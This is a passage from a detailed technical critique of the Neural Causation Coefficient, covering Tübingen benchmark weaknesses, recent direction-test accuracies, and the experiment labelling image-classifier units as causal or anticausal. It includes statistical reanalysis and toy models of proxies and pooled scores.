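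The pairs are not independent either. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) reports that the collection has since grown to 108 pairs, but they come from only 37 domains. Eight pairs relate the latitude of a country's capital to life expectancy there, differing only in sex and five-year period. Another eight relate the age or an ingredient of concrete to its strength, and seven relate the age of shellfish to their size or weight. A test that gets one pair in such a group right will probably get the others right too. If a test were always right or always wrong on a whole domain, there would in effect be only 37 pairs, and the standard error would be nearly seven points.

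The collection's official weights address this by giving less weight to pairs from the same source. This makes the average fairer but adds no information, and it lets a single unusual pair count as much as eight ordinary ones.

Some of the agreed causal directions are questionable. One pair lists returns on Hutchison shares as the cause of returns on Cheung Kong shares, although market-wide movements could affect both. Brogueira and Figueiredo count about 15% of the pairs as time series, in which each value depends on the one before, whereas most direction tests assume independent samples.

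The way people recorded the variables may also reveal which one is the cause. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) point out in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* that causes in the collection take discrete values, such as whole years of age, more often than effects do. A program could therefore guess the cause by picking the variable with fewer distinct values. When Brogueira and Figueiredo kept only pairs in which each variable had at least a third as many distinct values as there were data points, 39% of the total weight remained.

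The order of the columns is a simpler clue to the causal direction. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) reports that always guessing the more common order scores 72.2%, which corresponds to 78 of the 108 pairs. Any method biased towards picking one column as the cause can therefore gain accuracy by accident. NCC's combined output can't, because swapping the columns always reverses which column it picks.

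### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

None of the more recent comparisons described below tested NCC, but they show how well other direction tests perform on the same benchmark and how much a method's measured accuracy can change when someone else tests it.

*One Ruler* (Stienstra, June 2026) compared several methods under the same rules. Each method had to give an answer for every pair, could not be tuned on the benchmark, and was scored with the official weights. SLOPE, a method by Alexander Marx and Jilles Vreeken, scored highest. It fits curves in both directions and picks the direction that gives the shorter description of the data. It scored 77.2%, compared with a published 82.4%. Most of the difference came from two pairs on which SLOPE had abstained. They carry more than 5% of the total weight, and leaving them out raises the score to 81.7%.

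Stienstra's own method nearly matched SLOPE using an ordinary file compressor. It rounds both variables to 256 levels, sorts the points by one variable and compresses the sequence of changes in the other, then repeats this with the roles swapped. If X causes Y, sorting by X should give a smoother sequence that compresses better. The method scored 76.0% on the 100 pairs supplied with SLOPE's code. Only SLOPE was right on 20 of those pairs and only the compressor on 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. On Stienstra's set of 102 pairs, the compressor scored 74.7%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 85%.

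FoundCause (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) is closer to NCC, since it too learns only from artificial data. It is a transformer with about 139 million parameters, over four thousand times as many as NCC. It takes a table with any number of variables and predicts which cause which, as well as which pairs share a hidden cause. It was right on 78 of 102 Tübingen pairs (76.5%), but its score falls to 68.4% with the official weights because its mistakes fell on pairs with larger weights. It therefore beats two older methods, SLOPPY and HECI, when all pairs count equally (both score 60.3%), but scores slightly below them with the official weights (69.8% and 68.9%). It is well ahead of the other pretrained networks in the comparison, which scored between 50.0% and 67.6% unweighted.

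FoundCause also gives some reason to doubt that a network will find the footprints unaided. It receives 45 precomputed statistics for each pair of variables, including measures of asymmetry between them. When Blöbaum and his co-authors retrained it without these statistics, its F₁ score on 14 datasets with several variables fell from 0.531 to 0.169. F₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true arrows that a method finds with the share of its predicted arrows that are true. NCC receives only the raw points, although its task, with only two variables, is much simpler.

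In December 2025, Brogueira and Figueiredo compared nine established methods on the Tübingen pairs and found accuracies from 39.7% to 71.5%. They also trained their own network, SynthNN, on artificial scatterplots and tried four ways of presenting the points to it. One was close to NCC's, with an embedding for each point, but kept the largest value of each embedding coordinate instead of the average. Presenting the scatterplot as an image worked clearly better, so they dropped the other three. SynthNN averaged 67.0%, and its accuracy varied considerably with the random numbers that training started from. This average also benefited from the benchmark, because the researchers had adjusted the mix of artificial data to make the nine other methods score on it as they do on the Tübingen pairs.

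In April 2026, the same two researchers published results for a new method of their own and 17 others. The table below compares results from four familiar tests. The "slope rule" is the method of Daniušis and colleagues described earlier and is unrelated to SLOPE. The June and FoundCause figures use the official weights.

| Method | December 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 | FoundCause evaluation |
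|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 39.7% | 60.4% | – | – |
| Slope rule | 65.1% | 60.9% | 66.1% | – |
| Comparison of prediction errors | 70.2% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| SLOPE | 71.5% | 73.3% | 77.2% | – |

The additive noise result changed by more than twenty points between two papers from the same researchers. For the earlier paper, they replaced the method's independence test with a faster one. That paper's score of 39.7% is worse than guessing, which may be due to a fault in the replacement test rather than in the additive noise model. The slope rule's score also depends on how one rescales the variables. It scored 66.1% in June with variables rescaled to equal ranges, but Stienstra got 54.5% with equal variances.

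The accuracy of comparing prediction errors depends heavily on which curve one fits. The 70.7% in June comes from the simple curve that the method's developers had reported as best on real data. Stienstra estimates that choosing the type of curve beforehand would give only 63% to 65%, and the FoundCause evaluation, which used a cubic polynomial, got 63.7%. People have often quoted 77.5% for this method, but Stienstra could not find that number in the original paper and thinks somebody copied the result of a different method on simulated data.

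Brogueira and Figueiredo name three other methods that train on the Tübingen benchmark pairs before predicting their causal directions, and warn against taking the resulting scores at face value.

The highest recent figure by far is Tamim's 96% on all 108 pairs, from February 2026. The method trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and treats the direction that trains faster as the causal one. Training ends when the average squared error on fresh data drops below 0.05. Both variables have variance 1, so a network reaches this target only if its input explains more than 95% of the variation in its output. Many real relations are far looser, such as the one between age and hourly wages. If neither network reaches the target within 10,000 steps, the two tie and Tamim's rule doesn't determine a direction. The way ties are broken therefore matters a great deal,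 because always choosing the more common column order would already be right for 72% of the pairs.

Tamim's simulations give another reason for doubt. When Y is X² plus noise, all 30 verdicts count as correct in one experiment and all 10 count as wrong in another. Neither Stienstra nor the April or FoundCause comparisons included the method. Until someone reruns the method with the column order randomised, the 96% is weak evidence that direction tests have improved so much.

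Excluding that figure, the best methods that had to answer every pair and were not trained on the benchmark scored between about 70% and 77%. Ten years of work have not clearly improved on NCC's 79%. That score is slightly higher, but it comes from a different version of the collection, and the gap in scores is within the sampling error.

### Data unlike the training data

A method's accuracy on the Tübingen pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy on other kinds of data. In the April 2026 paper by Brogueira and Figueiredo, LCUBE, a method that fits smooth curves, was right on every pair in five simulated collections but scored 58.9% on the Tübingen pairs. SLOPE scored 73.3% on the Tübingen pairs but between 7% and 28% on those simulated collections. A method that scores 7% is consistently mistaking effects for causes, and more data would only make it do so more consistently.

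Researchers designed both of those methods by hand. A trained network has the further problem that its assumptions come from its training data rather than a written formula. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, using networks that predict causal graphs of ten or more variables. They measured AUROC, the probability, in per cent, that a network gives a true link a higher score than an absent one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

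AVICI, a network that other researchers trained on a wide range of simulated systems, scored 97.8 on new simulations similar to its training data and 62.3 on real measurements of 11 proteins. PC, an older method that uses no training data, scored about 60 on the simulations and 67.1 on the proteins.

To find out what causes such drops, Deng and colleagues changed one property of the simulated data at a time. They trained another kind of network to predict which variables are linked, but not the direction of each link. On one type of data, it scored a perfect 100 when the training and test data matched. Its score fell to 91.7 when the noise had a different distribution in training, to 85.4 when the graphs had a different structure, and to 66.5 when the mechanisms were different functions. Across all six types of data, changing the mechanisms lowered the score by between 16 and 42 points.

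Varied training data did not solve the problem. In another version of the experiment, the network was trained on every mechanism, noise distribution and type of graph in the test, but never in the combinations tested. It scored 74.4 on the data where it had previously scored 100. Deng and colleagues conclude that such networks memorise particular combinations instead of learning the separate components.

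These experiments used larger graphs, and their detailed results concern links between variables rather than the direction of those links, so the numbers don't apply directly to NCC. NCC probably also depends on its training data, which has one family each of causes, curves and noise. With only two variables, a "different graph" would mean an unrelated pair or a pair with a confounder. The training set's shuffled examples cover unrelated pairs, but it has no examples with confounders.

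NCC's 79% accuracy on real pairs, such as altitude and temperature, shows that it can cope with some change from its training data, which was generated from splines. It doesn't show how large a change NCC can cope with, or what kind.

### Scatterplots of network activations

A plot of a unit against a class score differs from both the artificial scatterplots and the Tübingen pairs, because training has shaped the distributions of both numbers and the network computes both from the same pixels. More importantly, nobody has labelled these plots with true directions. The experiment was meant to find out whether the thing a unit signals is a cause or an effect of the object, so we can't compute NCC's accuracy on these plots. It could be 79%, but it could also be well below 50%, as SLOPE's was on simulated data.

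A large collection of photographs doesn't remove this uncertainty. It makes the shape of each scatterplot clear and NCC's output stable, but a stable output can be wrong. Errors also don't necessarily cancel out over many units. The units come from the same layer of the same network, so their scatterplots probably have properties in common, and a property that makes NCC misclassify one scatterplot may make it misclassify hundreds.

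Even with an accuracy of 79%, many of NCC's labels for the rarer direction would be wrong if the other direction were much more common. Suppose that 90 units out of 100 represent effects of the object and 10 represent causes, and that NCC is right 79% of the time for each kind. It would correctly label about 8 of the causes but also label about 19 of the effects as causes. Fewer than a third of the units labelled "cause" would represent causes.

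Looking only at the most extreme scores might help. In Stienstra's test, the compressor's accuracy rose from 74.7% over all pairs to 88.9% over the quarter with the most extreme scores. But this helps only if the method gives weaker scores when neither variable causes the other. Stienstra checked this with 500 simulated pairs in which X caused Y and 500 in which a hidden variable caused both. The compressor's typical score was about six times smaller for the confounded pairs. SLOPE's confidence was slightly higher for them, and NCC might behave like either method.

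Networks that explicitly look for confounders do not yet help much. In FoundCause's own evaluation, on 14 benchmark datasets with 15% of the variables hidden, it identified the confounded pairs with an F₁ of 0.087, and the two other methods tested scored lower.

NCC could still be useful for comparing groups of units, even if it is often wrong about single ones. If its mistakes are equally common in both groups, a difference in average score would reflect a difference in causal direction. This condition is hard to meet when comparing units that respond to an object with units that respond to its surroundings. The object units may well have a stronger statistical relation to the class score, and the strength of that relation affects how far NCC's output lies from ½.

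## Scoring the units of an image classifier

Lopez-Paz and colleagues had no known answers against which to check NCC's scores for the units, so they tested a prediction. They expected many anticausal features to be parts of the object, so the units that NCC scores as most anticausal should depend more on the pixels inside the object's *bounding box*, the rectangle around it, than the units it scores as most causal do. They expected little or no such difference for the pixels outside the box, because an object's surroundings include both causes and effects of its presence.

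This required two measurements for every unit and category. The first is NCC's output for a scatterplot, obtained without the bounding boxes. The second, which doesn't use NCC, is how much the unit's value changes when the object or its surroundings are removed from the image.

### Ten thousand scatterplots

The 18-layer ResNet that supplies the 512 unit values was trained on photographs from ImageNet. The second network, which turns those values into class scores, was trained on the 11,541 photographs of Pascal VOC 2012. The twenty categories in Pascal VOC are people, seven kinds of vehicle, six kinds of animal and six household objects (bottles, chairs, dining tables, potted plants, sofas and televisions). The measurements come from a third collection, Microsoft COCO, in which 99,309 photographs show at least one object from these categories.

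Neither network was trained on COCO, so the class scores can't simply be memorised labels, but they can still be wrong. Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe the scores as highly correlated with what is in the scene, though they don't report the second network's accuracy on COCO.

They rescaled each photograph so that its shorter side was 224 pixels long, then cropped it to the central square. The crop removes a quarter of the width of a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, and can remove an object near the left or right edge.

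They then drew one scatterplot for each pair of unit and category, with one point per photograph. That makes 512 × 20 = 10,240 scatterplots and about a billion points.

The group plotted the units against the class score rather than COCO's yes-or-no labels for the objects in each photograph, because NCC had learned only from continuous variables that can take any value, positive or negative. They kept the score as log-odds because any given category is absent from most photographs, so probabilities would bunch up just above zero. Car scores of −7 and −5 correspond to probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0067, which would be almost the same point on a scatterplot, while scores of 0 and 2, equally far apart as log-odds, correspond to 0.5 and 0.88.

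The group took each unit's value before the ResNet's last ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because NCC's training data contained nothing like the values ReLU produces, which are never negative and may often be at or near zero. However, differences among negative values can now influence both measurements, even though ReLU erases those differences before they reach the ResNet's own output layer.

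NCC gave each unit a causal score and an anticausal score for each category. The main result comes from comparing the top 1% of the 512 units on each score, or about five units of each kind per category.

### Blacking out the object or its surroundings

For the second measurement, the group made two altered copies of each photograph. The *context-only* copy has all pixels inside the category's bounding boxes set to zero, and the *object-only* copy has all pixels outside them set to zero. The group then ran both copies through the ResNet.

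Let uⱼ be a unit's value for photograph j, and let cⱼ and oⱼ be its values for the context-only and object-only copies. The two ratios are

object ratio = Σⱼ |cⱼ − uⱼ| / Σⱼ |uⱼ|

context ratio = Σⱼ |oⱼ − uⱼ| / Σⱼ |uⱼ|.

The object ratio uses the context-only copy because that copy lacks the object. A high object ratio means that the unit's output changes a lot when the object is removed, and a high context ratio means that it changes a lot when the surroundings are removed. A unit can score high on both.

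The original texts contain a few slips that could confuse a reader. The published paper sometimes has "feature j" or "feature f" instead of "feature l", although j numbers the photographs, and once has "object-context ratios" in place of the object ratios. In a sentence about training NCC, the 2016 preprint calls it "RCC", which is the name of an earlier method.

Here is an invented example with one unit and three photographs, of which the second shows no car.

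| Photograph | Original value | Car blacked out | Surroundings blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (car) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 (no car) | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 (car) | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The original values add up to 6 in absolute value. Blacking out the car changes the unit by 1.5, 0 and 2, so the object ratio is 3.5/6, or 0.58. Blacking out the surroundings changes it by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the context ratio is 1.2/6, or 0.20.

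The group calls these definitions heuristic, and they have some odd properties. Adding 10 to each of the unit's values would leave the shape of its scatterplot unchanged but cut the object ratio from 0.58 to 0.10. A unit whose values are close to zero can also have high ratios even if its values change little in absolute terms.

Blacking out the cars in a photograph that has none changes nothing, and blacking out everything else removes the whole picture. The paper's wording suggests that the sums include such photographs. If so, the object ratio partly reflects how large a unit's values are when a car is present compared with when one isn't. If only the two car photographs in the example counted, the object ratio would be 3.5/5, or 0.70.

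Lopez-Paz and colleagues warn that blacking out pixels is not an intervention on the scene. They use it only to estimate how much of a unit's value comes from the object's box. Towing a parked car away would reveal the road behind it and remove its shadow, whereas blacking out its box keeps that road hidden and leaves any shadow that falls outside the box.

The box is also a poor outline of the object. A bicycle's bounding box is mostly background, visible between the spokes and through the frame, so a unit that responds to asphalt could have a high object ratio for bicycles. Blacking out part of the picture also adds a sharp-edged blank rectangle. The ResNet learned from ordinary photographs, so some units may react strongly to the rectangle itself.

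The rectangle may be grey rather than black, because the group inserted the zeros after normalising the image, to get "true zero pixels". Normalising usually means subtracting the average colour of the training photographs, so a zero would represent that average, a mid-grey. This is probably harmless, and perhaps better than black, since grey is a less extreme input.

### What the group found

In all 20 categories, the top 1% of anticausal units had a higher average object ratio than the top 1% of causal units. For the top 20%, or about 102 units of each kind, this held in 16 categories. The context ratios showed no consistent difference.

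The group published the ratios as a bar chart of averages and standard deviations, without a table of values. The counts of 20 and 16 reflect only which average was higher, so a category with a small difference counts as much as one with a large difference.

The result for the top 20% may be weaker because NCC's most extreme scores are its most reliable, or because the pattern depends on a few unusual units. Results for cut-offs between 1% and 20% might help distinguish these explanations, but the group reported none.

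The absence of a pattern in the context ratios does little to confirm the group's hypothesis, since meaningless scores would also produce no pattern. But it helps rule out two other explanations for the anticausal units' higher object ratios. If these units merely had values close to zero, their context ratios would tend to be higher too, because both ratios are divided by the total size of the unit's values. The same would be true if the units reacted strongly to any blank area.

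A more serious possibility is that the "causal" units have little to do with the object. The group took the top-ranked units from each list but didn't publish the scores. The version of NCC it used was trained to return ½ for unrelated variables. If NCC scored nearly every unit with a clear relation to the car score as anticausal, the five "most causal" units could be ones with scores near ½, which hardly respond to cars. The anticausal units would then change more when the cars disappear because they respond to cars, whatever the causal direction.

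As a check, the group replaced NCC's scores with the correlation between unit and class score, and then with the absolute value of that correlation. Neither gave a similar result. Ranking by absolute correlation puts the units most strongly related to cars at one end and the unrelated ones at the other, so it should have produced a similar pattern if the strength of the relation explained the NCC result.

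The check is reassuring but incomplete, because correlation can miss nonlinear relations and ignores the shape of each variable's own distribution, to which NCC may well be sensitive. The null result is also a little surprising, since units that track the car score closely would be expected to change more than others when the cars disappear. The ratios may be too noisy to show this with five units per group, or dividing by the size of the values may hide it, but it is hard to tell without the numbers.

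The published paper concludes from the result that anticausal features tend to be object features, and that NCC must have distinguished causal from anticausal features effectively. But the result shows only that the units NCC labels anticausal tend to be object units. Drawing the first conclusion from this requires assuming that NCC's labels are right, which is the second conclusion, and drawing the second requires assuming the first.

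Despite this circularity, the result is evidence for both claims, because the pattern should appear if both are true, and it did. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the pattern would have been if NCC's labels had nothing to do with causal direction. The group's wording became firmer between versions, although the counts stayed the same. The 2016 preprint says the experiments "indicate" causal signals, whereas the 2017 paper describes their existence as established.

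### The odds of twenty out of twenty

The 2017 paper, unlike the preprint, also calculates how likely this result would be by chance. If NCC's scores were meaningless, each category would be like a fair coin toss, and the probability of twenty heads in a row is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

The paper does not give the probability for 16 out of 20, but it can be calculated the same way. Of the 2²⁰ possible sequences of heads and tails, 4,845 have exactly 16 heads, 1,140 have 17, 190 have 18, 20 have 19 and one has 20. The probability of 16 or more is therefore 6,196/1,048,576, or about 0.006. A one-sided probability is reasonable here because the group predicted the direction beforehand.

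Both figures assume that the twenty categories are independent, but they clearly aren't, because all twenty comparisons use the same 512 units from a single ResNet, the same trained copy of NCC and largely the same photographs. One photograph may show several categories, such as a person, a dog and a sofa. NCC might also give a unit with an oddly shaped distribution an extreme score whichever class score it is paired with, and that unit would then be in the top five for many categories. If the same few units came top every time, twenty comparisons would provide little more evidence than one.

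A simple model, which is not in the paper, shows how much this can matter. Suppose NCC's scores are meaningless, and each of the 20 categories has its own random number. One more random number is shared by all the categories, and all 21 are drawn independently from the same distribution. The difference in object ratio for each category is its own number minus the shared one. Any two differences then have a correlation of 0.5. All 20 differences are positive only if the shared number is the smallest of the 21, which has a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. At least 16 are positive if the shared number is among the five smallest, which has a probability of 5/21, or about 24%.

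| Outcome | Independent categories | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 out of 20 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| At least 16 out of 20 | 0.006 | 0.24 |

The true correlation could be much lower than 0.5, and the group's figures aren't enough to estimate it. Twenty out of twenty is still a striking result, but "one in a million" overstates the evidence, perhaps by a factor of thousands.

The group's data would allow a better test. One could shuffle NCC's scores among the 512 units, keeping each unit's twenty pairs of scores together to preserve the overlap between categories, and then count the categories in which the supposedly anticausal units have the higher object ratio. Repeating this thousands of times would show how often chance produces twenty out of twenty.

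Even that test would apply only to this one ResNet. A network's units depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from, so a second network of the same design would have different units. To learn whether the pattern is common among image classifiers, one would have to train several networks and treat each as a single observation.

### "Bus causes car"

In a footnote, Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment in which they applied NCC to the class scores of two categories at a time, such as bus and car. They list the eight strongest relations among the 190 pairs that twenty categories make. In one, buses come out as a cause of cars. The other seven are between household objects. Dining tables come out as a cause of bottles, chairs and plants, televisions as a cause of chairs and sofas, and chairs as a cause of plants and sofas.

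Some of these verdicts are plausible under the group's definition of causation, which compares how often removing each kind of thing would make the other disappear. Without a dining table, the bottle would have nothing to stand on and the chairs would probably be somewhere else. People also arrange sofas to face televisions, although they might just as easily buy a television for a room that already has a sofa.

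"Bus causes car" is harder to defend. Removing a bus from a street would leave the cars where they are. Buses and cars appear together because both use roads, so the road is a confounder, and NCC had no confounders in its training data. "Chair causes plant" has the same problem, since both are there because somebody furnished a room. Alternatively, the second network may partly confuse buses with cars, since both have wheels, windows and headlights. A bus would then raise the car score even in a photograph without cars, and the relation would be between the two scores rather than the vehicles.

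The seven household verdicts can also be ranked so that every arrow runs from an earlier item to a later one: dining tables and televisions first, then chairs, then sofas, plants and bottles. Real causes could produce such an order, because causal relations without feedback never run in a circle. But so could a method that looked at each variable separately and always picked, say, the one with the lumpier distribution as the cause. The eight strongest verdicts, with no known answers to check them against, aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The list is best read as an illustration of the method's output, and the paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

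### Attempts to repeat the experiment

The preprint, the published paper and Lopez-Paz's 2016 thesis, *From Dependence to Causation*, all describe the same experiment. The thesis gives the same figures, 20 out of 20 and 16 out of 20, and the same eight relations between objects.

*Treatment Learning Causal Transformer for Noisy Image Classification* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) is the only outside report of a successful repeat. The paper is mainly about classifying photographs that have been masked, blurred with noise or otherwise altered. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues write that they rebuilt NCC and found that all the anticausal scores on COCO were larger than the causal ones, as in the original. They presumably mean the object ratios of the top anticausal and top causal units, since comparing NCC's own scores would be a different experiment. They give no numbers for this result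 and don't list the categories they tested.

In a bar chart in the same appendix, Yang and colleagues report a version of the object ratio adapted to altered photographs. They computed it for the top 1% of causal and anticausal units, once with a 34-layer ResNet and once with a network of their own, and describe the results as coherent with the earlier study. The photographs came from three pairs of COCO categories chosen for their similar characteristics and backgrounds: giraffes and elephants, stop signs and fire hydrants, and bicycles and motorcycles. They call these "causal pairs", although neither category in a pair causes the other. Only bicycles and motorcycles were among the original twenty categories.

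This is some evidence that the pattern is not limited to one trained network. But the 34-layer ResNet is a deeper version of the same design, and the paper gives only a sentence and a chart without exact values, so we can't judge how large or consistent the effect was.

The evidence that other people can rebuild NCC itself is firmer. An unofficial version that euphoria0-0 published on GitHub, *Neural Causation Coefficient*, scored 78.74% on the Tübingen pairs, compared with 79% in the paper. The two figures probably don't measure exactly the same thing. A score on 100 equally weighted pairs would be a whole percentage, so 78.74% must involve weights or a different set of pairs. Still, the agreement suggests that the published description of NCC is complete enough to follow. The release also includes code for training the object classifier on Pascal VOC and for running NCC on COCO, but euphoria0-0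 reports no results for the images.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat on a newer kind of network, such as a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The closest later work, *Do Learned Representations Respect Causal Relationships* (Wang, 2022), applied a new test of causal direction to representations that networks had learned for labelled attributes in computer-generated scenes and photographs of faces. The test compares the representations of two attributes, so it doesn't show whether single units that NCC scores as anticausal respond more to the object.

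## What the score means when the class score is computed from the units

NCC labels a unit as an effect of cars when the scatterplot looks as if the car score came first and the unit's value followed. But the network calculates the car score (the log-odds) from the units, so every unit is a cause of that score, including the units that NCC labels as effects. Hugo Larochelle, a machine-learning researcher who summarised the preprint on the website ShortScience, found this odd.

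Larochelle guessed that this does no harm because NCC is applied to each unit separately, but said he would be curious to hear the authors' view.

In the 2017 version of the paper, Lopez-Paz and colleagues address this by treating both numbers as proxies. They take apparent causation between the wheel unit and the car score as a sign of causation between wheels and cars, so it doesn't matter which number the computer calculates first. Suppose a hiker's watch uses its temperature reading to correct its altitude reading. The altitude reading is partly an effect of the temperature reading, but a plot of the two could still show that altitude affects temperature. In *Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables*, Rojas-Carulla, Baroni and Lopez-Paz (2017) likewise accept that changing one proxy need not change the other, even if one of the things they stand for causes the other.

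Neither answer is complete. If the network's arithmetic hardly shows in a plot of one unit, something else must produce the asymmetry that NCC detects. The proxy defence works only if a plot of two proxies has the same asymmetry as a plot of what they stand for would have.

### One object and a hundred noisy units

A toy model, which comes from neither Larochelle nor the paper, shows what else could produce the asymmetry. Let O be the visible evidence of a car in a photograph, spread evenly from −1 (clearly no car) to 1 (clearly a car). The network has 100 units. Each equals O plus its own independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the car score c is the average of the units:

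fᵢ = O + Nᵢ

c = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀₀) / 100 = O + N̄.

Here N̄ is the average of the hundred noise terms, with a variance of only 1/100. The model contains no wheels, shadows or asphalt. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

fᵢ = c + (Nᵢ − N̄).

The remainder, Nᵢ − N̄, has zero covariance with N̄, because the covariance of Nᵢ with N̄ and the variance of N̄ are both 1/100. The variables are jointly Gaussian, so the remainder is independent of N̄. It is also independent of O, and therefore of c. The score and the unit therefore fit an additive noise model exactly, with the score as the cause and the unit as the effect.

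The reverse model doesn't fit because the variance of the score depends on the value of the unit. It is about 0.30 when the unit is at 0 and about 0.18 when the unit is at 2 or −2, whereas the variance of the unit is 0.99 at every value of the score. A unit value of 2 makes a high O likely, and since O can't exceed 1, the score varies less. No other curve would fit either, because by the theorem of Hoyer and colleagues, a linear relation with Gaussian noise can be reversed only if the cause is also Gaussian, and c isn't.

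Given enough photographs, an additive noise test would therefore identify the score as the cause of each of the hundred units, even though the network calculated the score from them. The independence is exact only because each unit is part of the average and so has a small causal effect on the score. If c averaged only the other 99 units, the remainder would be very slightly correlated with it.

The model also partly supports Larochelle's guess. The covariance between a unit and the score is 1/3 + 1/100. The first term comes from O, which affects both, and the second from the unit's own noise entering the average. This second term is the arithmetic link, and it contributes only about 3% of the total, so testing one unit at a time does make it nearly invisible. The other 97% comes from the common cause O, so a test that can only return "unit causes score" or "score causes unit" will tend to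 label the less noisy number as the cause.

Now replace one of the hundred with a unit g that has nothing to do with cars or with the other units. Perhaps it responds to a blue tint in the photograph. The score becomes

c = g/100 + (the sum of the other units)/100.

The second part is independent of g, so this is an additive noise model from the unit to the score. The second part isn't Gaussian, so the model can't be reversed, and the test correctly identifies the unit as the cause. Lopez-Paz and colleagues described the other units' values as an additional source of noise when NCC examines one unit. This is true for g, but when the unit responds to the car, the other units mostly measure the same car.

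In practice, NCC would probably give g a value close to ½. If g has the same variance as the other units, its correlation with the class score is about 0.02, compared with 0.51 for a unit that responds to the car. To reach a correlation of 0.5, g would need a weight of about 0.29 in the class score instead of 0.01. Even so, units like g could be among the five that the group ranked as most causal.

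The car is the only thing in the model's world, so nothing there causes anything else. An anticausal score can still arise because the class score pools many noisy readings of the same object. Blacking out the car would change the units that respond to O and leave g unchanged, so the anticausal units would have the higher object ratios, as they did in all twenty categories.

### What the anticausal label would then mean

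The label wouldn't be meaningless. The score is nearly a copy of O, and O does cause the unit's value. Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, build this into a method for pairs that may share a hidden cause T:

X = u(T) + noise

Y = v(T) + other noise.

They rescale both variables to variance 1 and estimate the amount of noise in each. If both amounts are large, they infer a confounder. If the noise in X is much smaller than the noise in Y, they infer that X causes Y, because a nearly perfect measurement can be treated as the thing measured. In the toy model, the rescaled noise has a variance of about 0.03 in the score and 0.75 in the unit, so their rule would identify the score as the cause. They concede that no mathematical rule determines when to treat a measurement and the thing measured as one variable.

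On this reading, "anticausal" means only that the car's presence changes the unit's value, which can be known without a direction test. It doesn't tell us whether wheels are there because of cars.

It is also unclear what it would mean to change the score on its own. In the toy model, nobody can change an average without changing at least one unit. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) calls such a relation constitutive rather than causal. For instance, the exact firing times of a set of neurons determine whether the set has a 30 Hz rhythm, but imposing the rhythm needn't determine the exact firing times.

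*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives an example closer to the class score. Today's air temperature hardly affects tomorrow's if "temperature" means the air right around the sensor, but affects it a great deal if it means the regional average. The two temperatures agree as long as people only observe them, but an intervention makes them differ. The car score and the car also go together in ordinary photographs, but overwriting the score in the computer's memory doesn't put a car in the street or change any of the 512 units. So "the score causes the unit" is false if "the score" means the number, but true if it means the evidence for a car that the number summarises.

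### Whether proxies preserve the causal direction

Defenders of the proxy argument could accept all this and reply that real photographs do contain wheels and asphalt, and that NCC may be detecting how these relate to cars. For NCC to do so, the measurements must preserve the causal asymmetry between these things and cars.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* that tests based on independent noise will generally fail to find the right causal direction when readings equal the true value plus independent error. The true value of the cause is then a confounder of the two readings. In their illustration, one variable causes another linearly, all the noise is uniform, and the error in measuring the cause has 1.4 times the standard deviation of the cause itself. The true cause is independent of the noise in its effect, but the measured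 cause isn't independent of the residuals.

Opposite causal relations can produce the same scatterplot when there are only two readings. In the invented example below, T can have any non-Gaussian distribution, and all the noise and errors are independent and Gaussian.

| | Asphalt causes cars | Cars cause asphalt |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | asphalt = T | car = T |
| Effect | car = T + noise of variance 0.5 | asphalt = T + noise of variance 0.5 |
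| Error in the asphalt unit | variance 1 | variance 0.5 |
| Error in the car score | variance 0.1 | variance 0.6 |
| Asphalt unit in total | T + noise of variance 1 | T + noise of variance 1 |
| Car score in total | T + noise of variance 0.6 | T + noise of variance 0.6 |

The last two rows are the same in both columns, so testing the two numbers cannot determine which column is true. That would require knowing the size of the errors, which nobody has measured for the ResNet's units.

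The errors are also likely to favour one direction. Training optimises the car score to indicate cars, but it doesn't optimise any single unit to measure asphalt. A direction test that tends to pick the less noisy measurement as the cause would therefore tend to conclude that the score causes the unit, even for asphalt, which is a cause of cars. This bias is a bigger problem for the proxy defence than the fact that the score is computed from the units, because it would remain even if the score came from a different network.

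Some causal discovery methods allow for measurement error. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) presents a method for finding the causal structure among the true variables from measurements that contain error. The method assumes that relations are linear, noise is non-Gaussian, and every confounder is measured, all of which are doubtful for photographs. Such methods also use several variables together, while NCC uses only one unit and one score.

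### The published results under both explanations

On the proxy explanation, NCC detects how wheels or asphalt relate to cars. On the pooling explanation, it detects that the class score measures the object more cleanly than any single unit does. Both predict that anticausal units will have higher object ratios, so the twenty-out-of-twenty result is not evidence for one over the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. In one of its examples, activations in some layer of a language model may predict very well whether the model refuses a request, but an earlier layer could hold a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Here, the visible evidence of the object could affect both the unit and the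 score.

The correlation check seems more decisive. If pooling explained the pattern in the object ratios, ranking units by absolute correlation should have reproduced it, but Lopez-Paz and colleagues found that it didn't. The proxy explanation fits this result a little better, since wheels and asphalt may be equally correlated with cars, but it too would predict low object ratios at the bottom of the ranking.

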